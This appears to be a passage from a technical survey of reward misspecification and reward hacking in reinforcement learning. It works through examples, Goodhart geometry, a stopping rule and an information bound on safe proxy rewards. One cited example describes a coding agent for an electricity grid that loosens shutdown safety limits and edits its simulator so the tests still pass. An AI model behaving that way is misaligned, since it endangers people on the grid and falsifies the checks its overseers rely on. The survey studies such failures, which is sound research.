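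In the first environment, a₁ keeps the agent where it is and a₂ moves it to the other state. An agent that does the task therefore ends up in s₁ and stays there, so a reward of 1 in s₁ and −1 in s₂ realises the task. In the second environment the two actions have the opposite effects, so the same choices lead to s₂ and the signs of the rewards must be swapped. No single pair of state rewards works in both environments, because it would have to make staying in s₁ both better and worse than staying in s₂.

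This example works only if the reward depends on the state alone, because a reward of 1 for each correct choice and 0 for each wrong one succeeds in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist when rewards can depend on actions and next states, and it isn't hard to construct one.

Suppose a robot enters one of three rooms at random, decides whether to press a button there, and stops. Alice accepts any policy that presses the button in at least two of the rooms. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the extra reward for pressing in each room. In the first environment, the robot enters room 1 with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.05. Pressing only in room 1 fails and pressing in the other two passes, so a separating reward needs

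0.9x₁ < 0.05x₂ + 0.05x₃, or 18x₁ < x₂ + x₃.

Rewards of 1, 18 and 18 for rooms 1, 2 and 3 work here. In a second environment the likely room is room 2, which requires 18x₂ < x₁ + x₃, and in a third it is room 3, which requires 18x₃ < x₁ + x₂. Adding these to the first environment's condition, 18x₁ < x₂ + x₃, gives 18S < 2S, where S is the sum of the three rewards, so S must be negative. But a robot that always presses must also outscore one that never does, and adding that condition across the environments makes S positive. So no single reward function separates successful policies from failing ones in all three environments, even though each environment has one that does.

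Abel and colleagues prove that for some sets of environments, no single reward realises the task in all of them. They conclude that Alice must know precisely which environment the agent will inhabit, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. If she can list the possible environments, she can check whether one reward works in all of them. Each environment has its own linear program with the same rewards as unknowns, so she can combine all the inequalities into one program. Solving it still takes polynomial time, and either yields such a reward or shows that none exists.

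In the driving example, the dry road requires a crash value c of −990 or lower, which also suits the icy road. On an evacuation route where the best driver arrives on 98% of trips, Alice wants the car to go, so driving must outscore parking. This requires 9.8 + 0.02c > 0, or c above −490, so no crash value fits all three roads. If the car's state records that it is evacuating, Alice can remove the conflict by giving parking a different reward on that route.

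The program guarantees nothing about a road missing from the list. A temporal-logic formula still means the same thing on such a road, but a reward derived from it may not lead to the right policy.

Learned rewards can also change in a new environment, sometimes harmlessly. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes models trained to predict the true reward on an expert's transitions. Adding a second goal block to a gridworld distorted one model's outputs, but the model still produced a good policy. Another learned reward would have led the agent to an object that destroys the goal. The size of the change in a model's outputs doesn't show whether the resulting policy will be good.

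### Why more optimisation can lower the true return

If a reward separates all the acceptable policies in an environment from the unacceptable ones, stronger optimisation does no harm, because increasing an acceptable policy's return can't make it unacceptable. An unhackable proxy is also safe by definition. If the reward guarantees only that optimal policies are acceptable, more optimisation can help, as it would for the dry-road driver who still crashes on 1.5% of trips.

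The danger arises when Alice has checked the order only among policies she has seen. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically how this happens in an MDP.

Suppose a robot passes two places on each trip. At the first it collects a parcel with probability x, and at the second it takes a shortcut across a flowerbed with probability y. The true reward is 2 for the parcel and −1 for the flowerbed. The designer forgot about the flowers and gives a reward of 1 for the time saved:

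true utility = 2x − y, proxy utility = 2x + y.

The policies fill a square, with x and y each between 0 and 1, and a robot that tosses a coin at each place is in the middle. The proxy rises most steeply when x increases twice as fast as y. Once x reaches 1, only y can increase.

| Policy | x | y | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Reaches the edge of the square | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
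| Fully optimised | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose Alice accepts only policies with a true utility of at least 1.2 and has seen only the first two policies. The proxy separates them correctly, so she might take a proxy utility of 2.75 as her threshold. The fully optimised robot exceeds that threshold, but its true utility is below 1.2.

The same thing happens in the polytope of occupancy measures. Inside the polytope, the steepest path follows the proxy's direction. If the angle between the true and proxy directions is below 90°, this first stretch raises true utility. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow the face, and the new direction may lower true utility. True utility can fall after the turn only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the face. In the example, these angles are about 53° and 27°.

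The path may turn many times before it reaches the optimum. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. As this gain shrinks, the path becomes closer to perpendicular to the proxy's direction, so true utility becomes more likely to fall.

### When to stop

This geometry gives a stopping rule. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. For each step from one policy to the next, let ΔU be the rise in proxy utility and Δη the distance between the two occupancy measures. She should stop before the first step for which

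ΔU / Δη < ‖r̂‖ sin θ,

where ‖r̂‖ is the length of the proxy's direction within the polytope. When this inequality holds, some reward within the angle θ ranks the new policy below the old one. Otherwise none does. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round and would stop before the first step.)

In the flowerbed example, the proxy rises at the full rate ‖r̂‖ until the path reaches the edge, and then at about 0.45 times that rate. The rule stops the robot at the edge because 0.45 is below the threshold of sin 53°, which is 0.8. If the designer knew that θ was at most 20°, the threshold would be 0.34 and the robot would continue. Continuing would be correct, because every reward within 20° of the proxy gives the shortcut a positive value.

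To see how common the decline is, Karwowski and colleagues generated grids, trees and random environments. They drew pairs of random rewards and mixed each pair in different proportions to get proxies at a range of distances from the true reward. Across 30,400 data points, true utility rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Designers don't choose rewards at random, so this figure doesn't estimate how often a carefully written reward would fail.

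The stopping rule prevented the decline in every case, but it caused an average loss of true reward that ranged from about 10% in random environments to about 44% in grids with a cliff. The rule stops training as soon as any candidate reward would fall, even if most would still rise. It also requires a correct upper bound on θ. If the true angle is larger than the bound, the policy may do as badly as one trained without the rule.

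### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

A reward can also succeed because of the algorithm its designer used while writing it. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues report that 92% of the 24 experts they surveyed had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They call a reward overfit to certain algorithms, settings and environments if another reward leads to worse performance on the true task there but better performance on it across a wider range.

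Booth and colleagues tested this in a version of the food-and-water grid that Muslimani and colleagues later used. The agent's true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They chose each number from nine values and excluded the obviously wrong reward functions, which left 5,196. They trained agents on these rewards with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and varied its discount factor and learning rate. They also compared three algorithms that use neural networks.

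Some rewards worked well in one setting and badly in another, and the rankings of rewards by true score were largely uncorrelated across settings. Part of this is expected, because a new discount factor changes the utilities themselves. A new learning rate leaves the utilities, and therefore the reward's ranking of policies, unchanged and affects only the agent's ability to find the good ones.

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for this task. Of these, 68% overfit their rewards, and 53% wrote rewards whose optimal policies differed significantly from what they intended. The second problem is more serious, because a better algorithm would only bring the agent closer to the wrong policy.

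Experts tended to score how good each state and action was, although the algorithm adds the scores up over time. For example, suppose an agent earns −1 when it is both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it is only hungry and 1 when it isn't hungry. The scores look sensible. Suppose also that food and water are six steps apart and the agent can eat for ten steps on average before it gets thirsty. A round trip then earns about

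(10 × 1 − 6 × 1 + 6 × 0.5) / 22 ≈ 0.32 per step.

Under this reward, the better policy is never to eat. An agent that stays at the water and drinks, and is thirsty a tenth of the time, earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35 per step.

More recent work tries to replace trial and error with a fixed procedure. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* derives the terms of a reward from people's stated objectives, avoids rewarding intermediate behaviour, and uses preference questions to narrow down the weights. This addresses the mistakes in the rewards, but a correct reward can still be hard for some algorithms to learn from.

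### Learned rewards and fresh policies

Preference learning often trains a policy and a reward together. The policy acts, people compare pieces of its behaviour, the algorithm refits the reward, and the policy trains on the new version. A good final policy may therefore result from the whole series of rewards, not just the last one.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, froze the final learned reward, trained a policy on it from scratch, and measured that policy's return under the true reward. They argue that if only the original policy works, the method has learned a policy rather than a reward.

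In Half-Cheetah, the simulated running task, McKinney and colleagues trained reward models on 2,000 comparisons generated from the true reward. Training the original policy for longer, up to eight million steps, raised its true return, but fresh policies trained on the resulting rewards did worse. At eight million steps, most of the comparisons involved behaviour that was already good, whereas at one million they covered the whole range. The researchers suggest that the reward model had too little data on poor behaviour to guide an untrained policy.

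On that explanation, the reward might rank good policies correctly and still be hard to learn from. A second experiment, in a two-room grid where the agent was supposed to stay in the inner room, shows that the reward itself can be wrong. McKinney and colleagues computed a nearly optimal policy directly from each learned reward, so difficulty in learning can't explain the failures. Some of the new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero.

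The original policies had rarely visited the outer room, and the reward networks gave some places there high rewards by accident. The coverage bound describes this problem, since the fresh policies visited states that were rare in the data. When McKinney and colleagues averaged the rewards of five networks, the accidental peaks shrank and every fresh policy did at least as well as its original. Averaging hardly affected the original policies, so a designer who tested only those would have seen no reason to use it.

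The evidence comes from simple environments, and even there the pattern varied. In another small grid, longer training increased the EPIC distance between the learned reward and the true one, but newly trained policies did no worse. For language models, the later *RewardBench 2* results on mismatched base models are consistent with the Half-Cheetah results.

One remedy is for the test data to include the behaviour that a stronger optimiser would produce. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* does this when choosing its training settings, by comparing trajectories from a policy trained on the faulty proxy, one trained on the true reward and a reference policy. Outside a benchmark, the designer has no true reward to train on, but she can still collect judgements on the behaviour of a policy trained on the proxy.

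### How much information a safe reward needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a new environment and stronger optimisation together. In its setup, the designer must fix a reward before she knows the environment, and the agent then learns the environment fully and maximises that reward. The reward is consequentialist, meaning it scores outcomes regardless of which actions produced them.

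Two baselines define a safety threshold. The first, V₀, is the best average true reward of any policy chosen without information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. The second, V̄, is the average true reward when a fully informed agent maximises a reward unrelated to the designer's. V̄ can be far lower than V₀, because a capable agent might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

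Marklund and colleagues count average performance below a threshold V† as catastrophic. This threshold can lie anywhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 to V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the second case. When V† equals V₀, "catastrophic" means only that the agent does worse than an uninformed policy.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for I(r; r̂), the number of bits of information that the proxy carries about the true reward. To reach the threshold, the proxy must satisfy

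I(r; r̂) ≥ D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2) / p,

where D(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

D measures how far apart the threshold and the lower baseline are. In each possible environment, an informed agent could bring about a given outcome with some highest probability. Averaging this probability over the environments gives one value for each outcome, and p is the largest of these values.

A simplified case shows where the division by p comes from. Suppose outcomes are either safe or unsafe and fall at random into L groups. Only one group will be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. For this outcome to be safe often enough, the proxy needs roughly D bits of information about each group. Information about one group doesn't help with another, so the proxy needs roughly L × D bits in total, which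 equals D/p because L = 1/p.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a lower baseline of 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. An answer to a two-option question carries at most one bit, so the designer would have to collect at least 2.3 million answers, which is expensive but possible.

Marklund and colleagues give a much larger figure for a coding agent that runs a company's software. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would have to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But the terabytes describe an outcome in full, whereas D depends on how hard it is to pick out a safe one. With a threshold of 0.5, D reaches one terabyte only if the lower baseline is about 2 to the power of −16 trillion. The baseline might be that low if nearly all conceivable outcomes are worthless noise, but they don't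 show that it is.

### What would weaken the bound

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is good gives no information about a nearly identical one. Real preferences don't work this way, so Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same true reward, and rewards are independent across groups. The bound has the same form, but p is now the chance of attaining some outcome in a group.

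How much this helps depends on whether similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments. Suppose nothing is random once the environment is fixed, and a group contains a million outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a million. If the outcomes are all attainable in the same environments, p doesn't change and the bound stays at 2.3 million bits. If they are attainable independently, at least one is attainable in 63% of environments, and the bound falls below 4 bits.

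Marklund and colleagues argue for the first case, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. This seems doubtful for a broad group of outcomes such as "the power stays on all year", since an agent that can't keep the power on in one way can often do it in another.

The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of what the agent can attain. If the outcomes an agent can easily reach tend to resemble the present, and people find most of them tolerable, the designer needs less information than the bound requires.

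The theorem also does not cover settings where the reward scores actions directly, as in imitation, where the designer keeps correcting the reward while the agent acts, or where the agent can ask her about it. Marklund and colleagues recommend studying continual updating of the reward. They leave open whether the result applies to systems that train with early stopping and then run with fixed parameters, since these systems do not explicitly maximise a reward when they run.

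In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent for an electricity grid earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety limits that trigger shutdowns and then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who foresees either trick can change the reward to prevent it, but may not be able to list every trick in advance.

### Limited optimisation and a safe fallback

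An agent that optimises less can manage with a worse reward. Marklund and colleagues model this with an agent that starts from P₀, an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, and shifts towards policies with higher proxy utility:

P(π) is proportional to P₀(π) e^(λU_r̂(π)).

The number λ sets the strength of optimisation. When λ is zero, the agent keeps the starting mixture, and as λ grows, the agent comes closer to purely maximising the proxy.

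However few bits the designer can provide, some proxy and some positive λ give an average true reward above V₀. The only condition is that the policies in the starting mixture sometimes differ in true value. The proof uses a proxy that is mostly noise with a small amount of the true reward mixed in, and shows that true value rises as λ first increases from zero.

The guaranteed gain may be tiny. Suppose the starting policies have true values of 0.4 and 0.6 and the true reward has a weight of 0.01 in the proxy. The average true value then initially rises by only 0.0001 per unit of λ. The paper's claim that the right constraint "yields valuable outcomes" is therefore stronger than its theorem.

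The case for limited optimisation is stronger for safety than for performance. If proxy utilities lie between 0 and 1, no policy's probability can rise to more than e^λ times its starting value. If the starting mixture picks a failing policy 0.1% of the time, then with λ = 2 the agent picks one at most 0.74% of the time, even if the proxy is worthless. The same limit applies to good policies, so an excellent policy that was one in a million at the start remains very unlikely.

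A fallback policy also reduces how much the reward has to get right. Suppose Alice knows only that the right crash value is between −990 and −50, and she lets the car drive only if driving beats parking at every value in that range. On the dry road, a perfect driver earns 10 whatever the crash value, so the car drives. On the icy road, the best driver earns between −40 and 7, depending on the crash value, so the car parks. Alice only has to know whether driving is better than parking, so she doesn't have to settle on one crash value or rank the failing drivers.

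If −50 was the right value, she loses 7 on every icy trip by being cautious. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule has a similar drawback, since it gives up gains that would be losses under only some of the candidate rewards. The fallback also has to be acceptable wherever the agent might use it. For example, staying still is safe for a car in a driveway but not on a level crossing.
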